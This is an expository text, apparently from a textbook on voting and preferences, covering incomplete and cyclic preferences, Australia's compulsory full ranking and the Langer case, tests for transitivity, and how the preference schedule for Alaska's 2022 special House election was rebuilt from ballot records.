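Nielsen and Rigotti suggest that reversals reveal gaps in preferences that people are unaware of, which would mean that 98% of their subjects had incomplete preferences. That estimate is hard to accept, because someone with complete preferences who slipped at random in 5% of 45 comparisons would have a 90% chance of at least one reversal. Better evidence of such gaps is that reversals were most common in the comparisons where other subjects said they didn't know, with correlations of 0.83 and 0.80 in the two halves of the experiment.

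Other experiments find very different rates of indecision. According to Nielsen and Rigotti, about 10% of subjects showed indecision in studies from the 1980s, while 87% used a "not sure" option in a 2015 study. In *Choice, deferral, and consistency* (2022), 35% of subjects paid a small fee to put off choosing a headset. A model with transitive but incomplete preferences explained most of these subjects' choices better than the standard model. The range suggests that no single rate of incompleteness holds for every kind of question.

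Many public decisions are also harder than small gambles. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) quotes someone deciding which of two patients should get a kidney. One would live 10 more years and had a dependent, while the other would live 20 more years and had none. The participant said, "I wouldn't sleep well after making this decision." A forced answer would record which patient the participant chose but not how conflicted they felt.

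### Numbering every square in Australia

Australia has required voters for its House of Representatives to rank every candidate since 1918, and voting has been compulsory since 1924. Because the ballot is secret, nobody can punish a voter for leaving squares blank, but officials generally exclude an incomplete ballot from the count.

In *The Choice Not to Choose*, Orr describes two voters who told the High Court that they had no preference to express. The first was a socialist who refused to vote in a Senate election because every candidate supported capitalism. The court upheld his conviction in 1926, accepting that the law could require him to mark an order that expressed no real preference. One judge, Henry Higgins, disagreed, arguing that courts should not lightly assume that Parliament meant to make people "tell a lie".

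In the later case, Chief Justice Garfield Barwick answered that one of the candidates would represent the voter anyway, and that the voter used the ballot to say which of them they would prefer. This resembles the economists' reply, and it has some force. A voter who despises both major parties will still be governed by one of them, and may have a real view about which is worse. Requiring a full ranking can bring out that view, but a voter who has none will have to make one up.

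### The jailing of Albert Langer

From 1983, Australian officials counted some House ballots with repeated numbers, such as 1, 2, 3, 3, until they ran out of usable rankings. Voters could cast these ballots legally, but from 1992 section 329A of the Electoral Act made it a crime to encourage people to do so during an election campaign, with a maximum penalty of six months in prison.

According to The Independent, Albert Langer, a political activist in Melbourne, urged voters to put 1 and 2 beside minor or independent candidates and 3 beside every candidate from the big parties, so that their votes would never pass to Labor or the conservative coalition. By Arrow's definition, such a ballot is a complete and transitive ranking with a tie at the bottom.

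According to the Australian Electoral Commission's *1996 Election Report*, the High Court ruled on 7 February 1996 that section 329A was valid. The next day the commission obtained an injunction from the Supreme Court of Victoria ordering Langer to stop. He defied it, and on 14 February the court jailed him until 30 April for contempt of court, not directly under section 329A. The Federal Court dismissed his appeal against the injunction but released him on 7 March, after about three weeks.

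Griffith (1996), in *Langer to stay behind bars*, reported that Amnesty International considered Langer a prisoner of conscience and that even John Howard, who became prime minister that month, thought the law "foolish". The case also publicised the method. Orr counts 48,979 valid ballots in the 1996 election that ran out before expressing a preference between the two main parties. These were only 0.45% of the vote, but six times as many as in 1993.

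According to the encyclopedia article *Albert Langer*, Parliament repealed section 329A in 1998, and the same act made ballots with repeated numbers invalid. Australians could now campaign for Langer's method, but anyone who used it would lose their whole vote. Since then, a voter who likes two candidates and is indifferent among three others has had to invent an order for those three.

### Lost ballots and donkey votes

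In the 2025 election, 919,512 House ballots were invalid, or "informal" in Australian usage. The same people could also vote for the Senate, where voters have been allowed to leave some parties unranked since 2016. The table compares the shares of invalid House and Senate ballots. The national figures come from the Australian Electoral Commission's *Participation in the 2025 federal election* (2025), and the others from its *Informal votes by state* and *Informal votes by division* pages for both chambers.

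| | House, full ranking | Senate, partial ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Australia | 5.6% | about 3.5% |
| Victoria | 4.24% | 3.08% |
| New South Wales | 8.06% | 4.45% |
| Werriwa, in western Sydney | 17.26% | 7.73% |

Nationally, the difference is about 340,000 ballots. The requirement for a full ranking probably explains much of it, but not necessarily all, because the two ballots differ in other ways and some voters spoil their House ballot by following the Senate's instruction to number six boxes. In Missabotti, a polling place in New South Wales where staff may have given wrong instructions, 64% of the invalid House ballots had only the numbers 1 to 6, although there were eleven candidates.

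The Australian Electoral Commission's *Informal Ballot Paper Review* (2026) sorted about 250,000 of the invalid House ballots, mostly from districts with high rates of invalid voting. A quarter were blank, 16.9% had only a first choice, 12.3% stopped numbering at 6, and 37.0% had other mistakes in the numbering or method. These other mistakes made up 25.5% of invalid ballots where there were four candidates and 47.9% where there were thirteen, which suggests that many voters lose track or become impatient when the list is long.

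The Tally Room's *AEC releases report into informal voting* points out that if ranking were optional, ballots with only a first choice or the numbers 1 to 6 would count, and so would probably most ballots with other numbering mistakes. Between 29% and 66% of the invalid ballots in this sample would then be valid. The Australian Electoral Commission classifies all of these errors as unintentional. The Tally Room suspects that some voters know the rule and refuse to rank parties they oppose, but the ballots don't show which explanation is right.

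Other voters obey the rule by numbering the candidates straight down the page, regardless of preference, which Australians call a donkey vote. Officials can't reject these ballots, because a voter might sincerely hold that order of preference. Researchers can estimate how common donkey votes are only indirectly, by comparing how candidates do in different ballot positions, which Australia assigns by lot.

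A donkey vote, which ranks candidates in the order they are listed, always counts for the finalist listed higher. If 1% of ballots were donkey votes, reversing the order of the two finalists would change the margin by two percentage points, because one finalist would lose those votes and the other would gain them. Where ballot order is drawn by lot, the draw could therefore decide a close seat.

Before 2016, Senate voters could avoid this work by marking one party, whose registered list then supplied the rest of the ranking. A complete ranking was therefore often the party's rather than the voter's. On Line Opinion's *The Liberals, the senate, and preferences*, by a former senator, acknowledges that parties could trade these preferences in ways that disregarded their supporters' wishes. Victoria still used this system for its upper house in 2026, when the state government introduced a bill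 to abolish it. According to the Wangaratta Chronicle's *Upper House back room preference deals to end* (2026), the bill would have voters rank at least five parties or groups themselves.

### Optional and capped ballots

New South Wales lets voters in state elections stop ranking candidates whenever they like. The Poll Bludger (2020) reports that a parliamentary committee recommended the same for the federal House, because the difference between state and federal rules was causing many invalid votes in New South Wales. Labor senators called the proposal "a clear attack on compulsory voting", according to The New Daily (2020). The House still required a full ranking in 2025.

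The drawback of optional ranking is that ballots can run out of ranked candidates before the count ends. Duricy cites a review of 17 ranked elections in which the average share of candidates that voters ranked was never much more than 80%. A ballot that runs out still counts in the earlier rounds, unlike an invalid ballot.

Ballots that run out also weaken the winner's claim to a majority. Suppose an instant runoff among 100 voters ends with 45 votes for A, 40 for B and 15 ballots that rank neither. A wins with more than half of the remaining 85 ballots but less than half of all 100. If everyone had to rank both candidates, the winner would normally have a majority, and B would win if at least 11 of the 15 preferred B. But if those 15 voters have no preference, requiring them to rank both would overstate support for A or B.

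Some places instead limit how many candidates a voter can rank. New York City's 2021 Democratic primary for mayor had 13 candidates but allowed voters to rank only five. A limit keeps the ballot short and spares voters from ordering candidates they barely know. With a limit, voters may also leave a candidate unranked because they ran out of room.

A cap can change the winner. Suppose 24 voters choose among four candidates by instant runoff:

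| Voters | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | A | B | C | D |
| 8 | B | A | C | D |
| 4 | C | D | B | A |
| 3 | D | C | B | A |

With full rankings, D is eliminated first and C second. Their seven ballots then pass to B, who beats A by 15 to 9. If the ballot has room for only two choices, those seven ballots rank neither A nor B, and A wins by 9 to 8. The seven voters filled both lines and still had no say between A and B. They could have avoided this by ranking B second, but only if they had guessed who the finalists would be, so a cap favors voters who follow the polls.

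### When a full ranking manufactures preferences

When a form requires a full ranking, the harm from invented preferences depends on how people fill the gaps. If 1,000 people can't choose between X and Y and each tosses a coin, one alternative will rarely lead by more than 65 votes. If they all follow the order on the page, the alternative listed first will lead by 1,000. Familiar names and party instructions can have the same effect, and the resulting bias doesn't disappear as the electorate grows.

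Nielsen and Rigotti's results suggest that the problem is small when people make simple comparisons. Their subjects rarely said they didn't know, and when forced to choose, they repeated 86% of their strict preferences. Requiring a full ranking is therefore reasonable when there are only a few familiar alternatives and the group needs everyone's view on the final pair. Even then, the form should allow ties unless the counting rule can't handle them.

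Requiring a full ranking is more likely to produce made-up rankings when the list is long, when voters know little about the alternatives, or when the alternatives differ as much as law and music do. Optional ranking suits these cases better, although it gives people who rank more alternatives more influence on the later rounds. If the list is so long that the number of rankings must be capped, the organisers should set the cap high enough that most voters can include at least one likely finalist without guessing. They can also vary the order of the alternatives across ballots, which would stop donkey votes from favouring one candidate but would leave the made-up rankings in the data.

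## Checking rankings for transitivity

A form that requires a full ranking can hide gaps in a person's preferences, and any ranked list can hide a cycle. The buyer with the three boxes of ornaments still has to put one box first, and the finished list looks as consistent as anyone else's. Researchers test whether preferences are transitive by asking about the alternatives two at a time.

### A list or a set of pairs

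Asking about every pair of m alternatives takes m(m − 1)/2 questions, or 45 for ten alternatives and 190 for twenty. A form can be shorter if it skips questions whose answers seem to follow from earlier ones, such as whether someone prefers A to C after they have said they prefer A to B and B to C. This can more than halve the number of questions for ten alternatives, but it assumes transitivity, so the form can't detect a cycle.

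The format may also affect how people decide. In *Intransitivity of Preferences*, the psychologist Amos Tversky (1969) suggested that people are more likely to form an overall opinion of each alternative when they see the alternatives one at a time, and more likely to compare them feature by feature when they see them side by side. Comparing features can produce a cycle, but giving each alternative a single overall value can't, because the values form an order. A list may therefore prevent some cycles and hide others, and pairwise questions may create a few.

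### Counting cycles

Suppose a person answers every pairwise question once, without ties. Three alternatives form a cyclic triple if the answers about them run in a circle. The number of cyclic triples is

C(m, 3) − the sum of C(w, 2) over all alternatives,

where w is the number of comparisons an alternative wins. C(m, 3) = m(m − 1)(m − 2)/6 is the number of triples, and C(w, 2) = w(w − 1)/2. The formula works because every triple without a cycle has exactly one alternative that beats the other two. An alternative with w wins does this in C(w, 2) triples, one for each pair of alternatives it beats. Subtracting all of these leaves the cyclic triples.

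For example, suppose A beats B and C, B beats C and D, C beats D, and D beats A. A and B have two wins each, and C and D have one each. There are four triples, so the number of cyclic triples is 4 − (1 + 1 + 0 + 0) = 2. They are {A, B, D} and {A, C, D}. If the person had preferred A to D, all six answers would fit the ranking A, B, C, D, so one mistaken answer could have caused both cycles.

Two of the eight possible sets of answers about a triple are cyclic, so someone who tosses a coin for every pair will make a quarter of the triples cyclic on average. With four alternatives, that is one triple. The person in the example had more cyclic triples than that, with only one answer out of line. A coin tosser can also look perfectly consistent, since 24 of the 64 possible sets of answers about four alternatives contain no cycle. The test is much better with ten alternatives, because a coin tosser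 then averages 30 cyclic triples out of 120 and almost always has at least one.

Even with a long list, the number of cycles depends heavily on which answer is wrong. If a person with a clear ranking reverses two neighbours, the answers fit a slightly different ranking and no cycle appears. If k other alternatives lie between the two, reversing them creates k cycles of three alternatives. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, give an example with 102 alternatives in which one reversed answer can produce one such cycle or a hundred.

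### Several criteria and small differences

May (1954), in *Intransitivity, utility, and the aggregation of preference patterns*, asked 62 college students to choose between hypothetical marriage partners:

| | Intelligence | Looks | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | Very intelligent | Plain | Well off |
| Y | Intelligent | Very good-looking | Poor |
| Z | Fairly intelligent | Good-looking | Rich |

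The students preferred X to Y by 39 to 23, Y to Z by 57 to 5, and Z to X by 33 to 29. These majorities form a cycle, which can happen even if every individual is consistent. But 17 of the students gave cyclic answers themselves, all in the same direction as the group. They may have picked whichever partner was better on two of the three criteria. X beats Y on intelligence and money, Y beats Z on intelligence and looks, and Z beats X on looks and money.

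Seventeen out of 62 is 27%, close to the quarter that coin tossing would produce. But coin tossers' cycles would have split about evenly between the two directions, and all 17 ran in the same direction, so the students were clearly not guessing. They may still have been wavering. If each student had answered each question independently, with the class's overall proportions as the odds, we would expect about 19 cycles in this direction and one in the other. May's students answered each question only once, so we can't tell from their answers whether the 17 had stable cyclic preferences.

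Cycles can also arise when people ignore small differences. Tversky describes an employer who cares most about intelligence but knows that test scores are unreliable. The employer picks the candidate with the higher IQ if the gap is more than 3 points, and otherwise picks the more experienced one. Suppose the candidates are:

| | IQ | Years of experience |
|---|---|---|
| P | 120 | 6 |
| Q | 122 | 4 |
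| R | 124 | 2 |

P beats Q and Q beats R on experience, because the IQ gaps within those pairs are too small to count. The gap between P and R is large enough to count, so R beats P on IQ. The three choices therefore form a cycle, even though each is sensible.

If the employer looked only at IQ, the same threshold would make indifference intransitive without creating a cycle. P and Q would seem equally good, and so would Q and R, but R would be better than P. If the form doesn't allow ties and the employer tosses a coin for each of the two, there is a one-in-four chance that the answers put P above Q and Q above R, which creates an apparent cycle because R is also above P.

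Tversky also proved a more general result about people who compare alternatives feature by feature and add up the advantages. With three or more features, their preferences are guaranteed to be transitive only if each advantage counts in proportion to its size. The employer breaks this rule by giving a gap of 2 IQ points no weight and a gap of 4 points decisive weight.

### Tversky's gambles

Tversky offered students five gambles to see whether people produce such cycles reliably. Gamble a gave a 7/24 chance of winning $5.00. Each later gamble raised the chance by 1/24 and cut the prize by 25 cents, so gamble e gave an 11/24 chance of $4.00. Students saw the prize as a number but the chance only as a slice of a disc, which made small differences in probability hard to judge. Tversky expected some students to choose the larger prize when two gambles were similar and the better chance when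 they were far apart.

Eighteen Harvard undergraduates took a preliminary test, and Tversky invited back the eight whose answers fitted this pattern. Each chose between every pair of gambles 20 times over five weekly sessions. The table shows how often the first of the eight chose the gamble in the row over the one in the column.

| | over b | over c | over d | over e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 75% | 70% | 45% | 15% |
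| b | – | 85% | 65% | 40% |
| c | – | – | 80% | 60% |
| d | – | – | – | 85% |

This student usually preferred a to b, b to c, c to d and d to e, but chose e over a 85% of the time. If the winner of each pair is the gamble the student chose more often, every gamble wins twice. The formula then gives 10 − 5 = 5 cyclic triples, the maximum for five alternatives. Tversky found cycles of this kind in six of the eight students.

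In a second experiment, students chose between college applicants described by intellectual ability, emotional stability and social skills. Tversky selected 15 of the 36 students, and about 31% of their triples were cyclic. None of the 15 had noticed the cycles. One said, "I must have made a mistake somewhere," but then called the rule behind the cycles a reasonable way to choose.

### Changing rankings or cyclic preferences?

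Regenwetter and colleagues argue that such results don't show that anyone had intransitive preferences. They imagine a student, Jim, whose adviser always picks the meeting place nearest to where she has just taught. She ranks the places A, B, C on Mondays, B, C, A on Wednesdays, and C, A, B on Fridays. Over a term she chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A, each two-thirds of the time. Her ranking is transitive every day, but Tversky's method would find a cycle.

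Changing rankings can't explain every set of choices. Any ranking agrees with at most two of the three statements "A over B", "B over C" and "C over A", so if a person always has some ranking, the three percentages can't add up to more than 200%. The figures for Jim's adviser add up to exactly 200%. Another adviser who chose A over B 90% of the time, B over C 90% and C over A 30% would have a total of 210%, which no mixture of rankings can produce.

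Tversky's first student exceeds the limit too. The percentages for a over c, c over e and e over a are 70, 60 and 85, a total of 215. But with only 20 choices per pair, the excess could be due to chance. When Regenwetter and colleagues tested all the limits together, only one of the eight students broke them by a statistically significant amount, although Tversky had selected the eight for showing signs of intransitivity. The researchers then ran a similar experiment with 18 unscreened students, using three sets of five gambles. Only 2 of the 54 sets of answers, both from the same person, broke the limits significantly, compared with about three expected by chance.

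Passing this test doesn't prove that a person's preferences are transitive. Someone who follows one cycle half the time and the opposite cycle the other half chooses each alternative in a pair 50% of the time, so the three percentages total 150%, well within the limit. The test therefore shows only that rankings that change could explain most people's choices.

*Identifying Nontransitive Preferences* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani, 2024) uses the speed of people's choices to separate preferences from noise. People usually choose quickly when they clearly prefer one option, and are slower and make more mistakes when they are nearly indifferent. So if someone prefers x to y, their choices of y should be slow as well as rare. The researchers inferred a preference for x if, for every cutoff time, the person had chosen x within that time at least as often as y, and more often for at least one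 cutoff.

They applied this method to two earlier gambling experiments, one with 60 people and the other with 30. They could infer all the preferences around a possible cycle in 21% of cases in the first experiment and 54% in the second. On average, 19% and 14% of these, respectively, were genuine cycles. A typical person accepted a series of small cuts in the prize for small improvements in the odds, and then accepted a large cut in the odds to get the large prize back.

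This is better evidence of cyclic preferences than Tversky's counts, because random mistakes are unlikely to be consistently fast. This reasoning assumes that speed reflects strength of preference and that errors don't systematically favour one option. Both experiments used gambles chosen to test transitivity, so the percentages are a poor guide to how often voters have cyclic preferences among candidates.

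### Showing people their own cycles

Some cycles may be mistakes that people would correct if they noticed them. In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) asked 110 people whether they would let various rules make choices for them. Transitivity was accepted by 83%, and only 11% accepted the reverse rule, under which someone who prefers A to B and B to C gets C rather than A. Of those who accepted transitivity, 43% then violated it when choosing between gambles.

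The researchers showed people these violations beside the transitivity rule and let them change their choices, drop the rule, do both or leave everything alone. Of 41 cases, people changed their choices to fit the rule in 66%, dropped the rule in 5% and changed nothing in 17%. In the other 12%, they did both or made changes that left a conflict. People weren't just obeying whatever rule they saw. In 22 conflicts with the reverse rule, nobody kept that rule and changed their choices to fit it, and half the time they dropped it.

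In *Reconsidering mistakes*, Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026) reanalysed the data and agreed that people tended to see violations of transitivity as mistakes, but they found no such evidence for four of the other five rules. Their new experiment, with 451 participants, didn't test transitivity, so this conclusion still rests on the original 41 cases.

Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, reached a different conclusion with gambles that gave people a reason to violate the rules. The reason was regret, which a simple example can illustrate. Suppose someone draws a ball that is equally likely to be red, green or blue:

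| | Red | Green | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | €0 | €10 | €20 |
| Gamble 2 | €10 | €20 | €0 |
| Gamble 3 | €20 | €0 | €10 |

If a person most wants to avoid getting nothing when the other gamble would have paid €20, they choose gamble 1 over 2 because of the blue ball, 2 over 3 because of the green, and 3 over 1 because of the red. Judged separately, the three gambles are equally good because each gives the same chances of the same prizes.

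Herweg and colleagues left out implausible rules like the reverse of transitivity, which might have made the standard rules look better by contrast. They also let participants revisit all the relevant choices, whether or not those choices broke a rule. They counted a violation as intentional if the person kept violating the rule and didn't endorse it at the end. Across four rules, about 70% of the violations they could classify were intentional. Significantly more people also violated transitivity intentionally than by mistake. The two experiments used different gambles, so both results may be right, since people may correct a cycle that seems pointless to them but keep one that reflects something they care about.

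### The money pump

The best-known argument that cyclic preferences are irrational is that they let a trader take a person's money. *Transitivity and Completeness* explains this with the example of an ice cream customer. The customer starts with chocolate, pays a cent to swap it for strawberry, then swaps strawberry for vanilla, and vanilla for chocolate. The customer prefers each new flavour to the last, but ends up with the original ice cream and one cent less, and the trader can then repeat the process.

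One reply is that the customer could foresee the later trades and refuse the first one. After accepting strawberry, the customer would swap it for vanilla and then for chocolate, so the first cent buys nothing. The textbook answers that a customer who refuses to trade admits that the preferences have bad consequences but offers no other way to choose. It treats the money pump as a challenge to explain how someone with cyclic preferences should act, not as a proof that no explanation exists.

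A defender of regret could answer that the outcomes are not really the same, because having gamble 1 after turning down gamble 2 feels different from having it after turning down gamble 3. If we count these as separate outcomes, the person's preferences don't form a cycle. But we could explain away any cycle by dividing outcomes finely enough, and transitivity would then rule out nothing. Much of the disagreement is therefore about which differences between outcomes should count.

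Voters don't trade their rankings, so nobody is likely to pump money out of them. But a voter whose preferences form a cycle still has no clear first choice to put on a ballot. The money pump argument gives the voter a reason to change one of the three preferences, but no way to decide which.

### What to do with a cycle

Researchers who find a cycle in a respondent's answers can ask again, replace the answers with the nearest ranking, keep the pairwise answers as they are, or drop the respondent. The table shows how much this choice can matter in May's data. It applies several of these treatments to the 17 students with cyclic answers and leaves the other 45 unchanged.

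| Treatment of the 17 | X against Y | Y against Z | Z against X | Condorcet winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep their pairwise answers | 39–23 | 57–5 | 33–29 | None |
| Drop them | 22–23 | 40–5 | 16–29 | Y |
| Record them as X, Y, Z | 39–23 | 57–5 | 16–46 | X |
| Record them as Y, Z, X | 22–40 | 57–5 | 33–29 | Y |
| Record them as Z, X, Y | 39–23 | 40–22 | 33–29 | None |

The rankings in the last three rows are tied for nearest, because each reverses just one of a student's three answers. The data give no reason to prefer one of these rankings to the others, yet the choice decides whether X wins, Y wins or nobody does. A computer program that always breaks such ties in alphabetical order would favour X.

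With more alternatives, there may be only one nearest ranking. In the example with A, B, C and D, reversing the answer that D is better than A is the only single change that removes both cycles. But the person may have been surest of that answer. Maas, Bezembinder and Wakker (1995), in *On solving intransitivities in repeated pairwise choices*, propose a method for repeated questions that treats some errors as more important than others and reverses the less important answers. Even so, unless the researchers record what they changed, any fitted ranking will look as certain as one from a person whose answers had no cycles.

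Asking again lets the person decide which answer was wrong. But if researchers point out the conflict, some people may change an answer just to look consistent. Researchers can reduce this pressure by also repeating some questions that the person answered consistently, and by making it easy to leave any answer unchanged. Revising is also tiring. In one version of Nielsen and Rehbeck's experiment, people had to pay a dollar to choose for themselves instead of using a rule, and they left 33% of conflicts unresolved at the first opportunity and 65% at the last.

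Keeping the pairwise answers avoids inventing a ranking, and a group can still use them to look for a Condorcet winner or calculate Borda scores. Under the Borda count, a student who prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X gives each partner one point, so has no effect on which of them wins. Plurality and instant runoff are harder to use, because this student has no first choice. Keeping all the answers also means keeping careless ones. Random errors mostly narrow the margins between alternatives, but people who always pick the option on the left will favour whatever appears there, unless researchers vary the positions.

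Dropping respondents with cyclic answers is the riskiest choice when the list is short. With four alternatives, it would keep more than a third of the people who answered by coin toss and remove careful people who made a single slip that happened to create a cycle. It can also give more influence to people who consider only one criterion. A student who judged May's partners on looks alone would never produce a cycle, while one who weighed all three criteria might.

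Researchers who collect comparisons, whether of gambles or AI answers, can ask some of the questions twice. If people often change their answer on the same pair, many of their cycles are probably noise or changes of mind. If people repeat the same cycle, researchers should keep those answers and check whether the group's result depends on how the cycle is handled.

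## Building the preference schedule from real ballots

The vacation club's ten ballots were easy to turn into a preference schedule because every member filled in every line correctly. In a public election, some voters skip a line, rank the same candidate twice or put two candidates first, and someone has to decide what those ballots mean before grouping them. The work goes in this order:

1. Fix the list of alternatives.
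2. Interpret the marks on each ballot.
3. Apply a rule for ties, skipped ranks, repeated ranks and blanks.
4. Group identical rankings and count them.
5. Build the pairwise table.
6. Test whether the result depends on the earlier decisions.

Alaska's August 2022 special election for the U.S. House is a good example because the state published its ballot record and several researchers have rebuilt the schedule from it. The candidates were Mary Peltola, a Democrat, and two Republicans, Sarah Palin and Nick Begich.

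### Fixing the alternatives

Voters could also write in a name, so the first decision is whether to include write-ins on the list. According to the Alaska Division of Elections' *2022 Special General Election for U.S. Representative* (2022) page, officials look at individual write-ins only if all of them together come first or a close second. Otherwise they remove the whole group and pass each ballot to its next choice. RCVis' *Alaska House of Representatives Special Election*, a chart of the official count, shows 2,974 first choices for write-ins. Of those ballots, 1,274 passed to Begich, 982 to Peltola and 634 to Palin, and the other 84 had no usable next choice.

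That left three alternatives and 188,582 ballots. Horowitz (2026) reports in *Counting by the Book* that the state's record contains 192,289 ballots, so 3,707 were excluded. These were the 84 and another 3,623 without a usable first choice, for example because the voter left the contest blank or put two candidates first.

### Reading the marks

Election offices have different rules for skipped ranks, repeated ranks and overvotes, in which a voter gives the same rank to more than one candidate. The table applies three sets of rules to the same four ballots, using the descriptions by Horowitz and by McCune (2023), in *Ranked Choice Bedlam in a 2022 Oakland School Director Election*. Minneapolis ballots have only three lines, so the Minneapolis column extends the city's rules to a longer ballot.

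| 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | Alameda County, California | Minneapolis | Alaska |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| blank | A | B | blank | A, B | A, B | A, B |
| A | blank | blank | B | A, B | A, B | A |
| A | B and C | D | blank | A | A, D | A |
| A | A | A | B | A, B | A, B | A |

The second ballot is ambiguous. The voter may like B second best and have spread the marks out carelessly, or may have put B at the bottom to show dislike. If the voter meant to show dislike, the ballot can end up helping their least favourite candidate under Alameda's rule. If the voter likes B second best, Alaska's rule leaves them with no say once A is out.

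The third ballot contains a tie between B and C. A tie is a legitimate preference under Arrow's definition, but American election offices treat it as a mistake. Clelland (2023) points out in *Ranked Choice Voting and Condorcet Failure in the Alaska 2022 Special Election* that Alaskans could record a tie for second place by ranking only one candidate, but had no way to record a tie for first. A preference schedule can hold ties anywhere, with both names on one line, so it makes sense to keep the tie in the data and apply the office's rule as a separate step.

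McCune wrote that, as far as he knew, every American office ignores a repeated name like the one on the fourth ballot, but Horowitz found that Alaska's count sometimes does more. On one ballot from the state's November 2022 election, the voter ranked Begich first, second and third, and Palin fourth. A state regulation requires officials to "disregard" the repeats. If the repeats still count as marks, the ballot transfers to Palin when Begich is eliminated. If disregarding them leaves the second and third ranks blank, the ballot has two skipped ranks in a row and does not transfer to her.

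The state's counting software is proprietary, so Horowitz had to infer which reading it follows. Horowitz wrote Alaska's rules in Lean, a programming language for computer-checked proofs, and varied them until the totals matched every published round of every contest that needed more than one round. Only one of the combinations tested matched all 22 reports. Under it, repeated marks count as blanks when checking for skipped ranks, but as real marks when checking for overvotes. A ballot that ranked Begich first, and both Begich and Palin second, therefore had an overvote in second place and never transferred to Palin.

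Horowitz argues that this combination is hard to justify, since the same mark is treated as absent for one test and present for the other, and Alaska's courts prefer readings of election law that preserve votes. Across 115 contests, 34,836 ballot records contained repeated ranks and 9,535 contained overvotes, but only 75 counted for fewer rounds than they would have under Horowitz's reading of the law, and no winner changed. In the August 2022 election, the two readings differed on 29 ballots and put Peltola's final margin at 5,240 or 5,233.

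### Nine groups of voters

Horowitz counts 691 distinct ranking patterns among the 192,289 ballots. Once the write-ins are gone and the rules have dealt with the gaps and repeats, only nine remain. Graham-Squire and McCune give the schedule in *A Mathematical Analysis of the 2022 Alaska Special Election for US House*. Here each of its nine columns is a row:

| Voters | 1st | 2nd | 3rd |
|---|---|---|---|
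| 27,053 | Begich | Palin | Peltola |
| 15,467 | Begich | Peltola | Palin |
| 11,290 | Begich | – | – |
| 34,049 | Palin | Begich | Peltola |
| 3,652 | Palin | Peltola | Begich |
| 21,272 | Palin | – | – |
| 47,407 | Peltola | Begich | Palin |
| 4,645 | Peltola | Palin | Begich |
| 23,747 | Peltola | – | – |

The numbers add up to 188,582 voters, of whom 56,309, or 30%, ranked only one of the three candidates. A few may have tried to rank more. According to Ballotpedia's *United States House of Representatives special election in Alaska, 2022*, 47 of the 11,290 ballots in the third row stopped at Begich because of an overvote. If those voters marked both Palin and Peltola second, the row still describes their preference correctly.

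Clelland independently got the same nine numbers. This is good evidence that the arithmetic is right, but weaker evidence that the doubtful ballots were read correctly, because both teams chose readings that reproduced the official totals. Those totals also don't include the second choices of Palin's and Peltola's voters, which the state never had to count. Graham-Squire and McCune accept that the last six numbers might differ slightly from what the state would publish.

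A voter who ranked Palin first, Begich second and nobody third is in the same row of the schedule as one who ranked Peltola third. With three candidates, combining these ballots doesn't change the result under instant runoff, because a ballot never transfers to its last choice. It also doesn't change the ordinary Borda count, which gives no points for last place, or the pairwise table, as long as an unranked candidate counts as last.

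The merger does matter under some variants of the Borda count that give a ballot more points for ranking more names, usually to encourage voters to fill it in. Suppose a voter who ranks k candidates gives k − 1 points to the first, k − 2 to the second and so on, with 0 for the last one named and for anyone left out. A full ballot then gives 2, 1 and 0 points, but a ballot with two names gives 1, 0 and 0. If all 132,273 voters in the merged rows had ranked three candidates, Begich would beat Peltola by 166,496 points to 123,223. If they had all stopped at two, Peltola would win by 52,052 to 42,520. The actual totals are presumably somewhere in between, but nobody can calculate them from the nine rows.

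Some of these variants cause no trouble. If a ballot naming k candidates gives k points to the first and 1 to the last, adding a third name raises all three candidates' totals by one point and leaves the winner unchanged. But whoever builds a schedule rarely knows which rule others will apply to it, so publishing the unmerged groups as well is safer.

### The pairwise table and its denominators

To compare Begich with Peltola, take everyone who ranked Begich first (53,810) and add the Palin voters who ranked Begich second (34,049). That makes 87,859. The same steps give Peltola 75,799 + 3,652 = 79,451. The 21,272 voters who ranked only Palin expressed no preference between the other two. The full results are:

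| Pair | Prefer the first | Prefer the second | No preference recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Begich and Peltola | 87,859 | 79,451 | 21,272 |
| Begich and Palin | 101,217 | 63,618 | 23,747 |
| Peltola and Palin | 91,266 | 86,026 | 11,290 |

Begich is the Condorcet winner, but instant runoff eliminated him first because he had the fewest first choices. Palin then gained 27,053 votes from his ballots and Peltola gained 15,467, and Peltola won by 91,266 to 86,026.

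How impressive these victories look depends on the denominator:

| | Share of ballots with a preference | Share of all 188,582 |
|---|---|---|
| Peltola over Palin | 51.5% | 48.4% |
| Begich over Peltola | 52.5% | 46.6% |
| Begich over Palin | 61.4% | 53.7% |

The ballots with a preference in the first row are the ones still counting in the final round, so the official result gives Peltola a majority. A supporter of Peltola could compare her 51.5% with Begich's 46.6%, and a supporter of Begich could compare his 52.5% with her 48.4%. Both comparisons mix denominators, and even with the same denominator, the two percentages would describe contests against different opponents. Only the row that compares Begich and Peltola is direct evidence of voters' preference between them.

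The missing preferences could have reversed two of these results, but only if voters who ranked one candidate differed a great deal from those who ranked more. For Peltola to beat Begich head to head, at least 14,841 of the 21,272 Palin-only voters, or 70%, would have had to prefer her. Only 10% of the Palin voters who ranked a second candidate chose Peltola. For Palin to win the final round, she would have needed 73% of the Begich-only voters, and she got 64% of the Begich voters who ranked someone second. Begich's lead over Palin is larger than the number of ballots with no preference between them, so those ballots could not have overturned it.

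The order of elimination could have changed more easily, since Palin had only 5,163 more first choices than Begich. Graham-Squire and McCune imagine that 6,000 voters who ranked only Palin had instead ranked Peltola first and Palin second. Palin would then have been eliminated, and most of her transferred ballots would have gone to Begich, who would have beaten Peltola by 87,859 to 85,451. Gaining first-choice votes would have made Peltola lose, which theorists call a monotonicity paradox. Anyone with the schedule can check for this by moving ballots from one row to another.

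### What a blank is worth

The Borda count needs a rule for candidates whom a voter leaves unranked, and the rule can decide the winner. Suppose five voters list only A, and four rank B, C, A. With the usual 2, 1 and 0 points, the totals are:

| Rule for unranked candidates | A | B | C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No points | 10 | 8 | 4 | A |
| Equal shares of the remaining points | 10 | 10.5 | 6.5 | B |

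Under the second rule, each of the five short ballots splits its one remaining point between B and C, so B gains 2.5 points and overtakes A.

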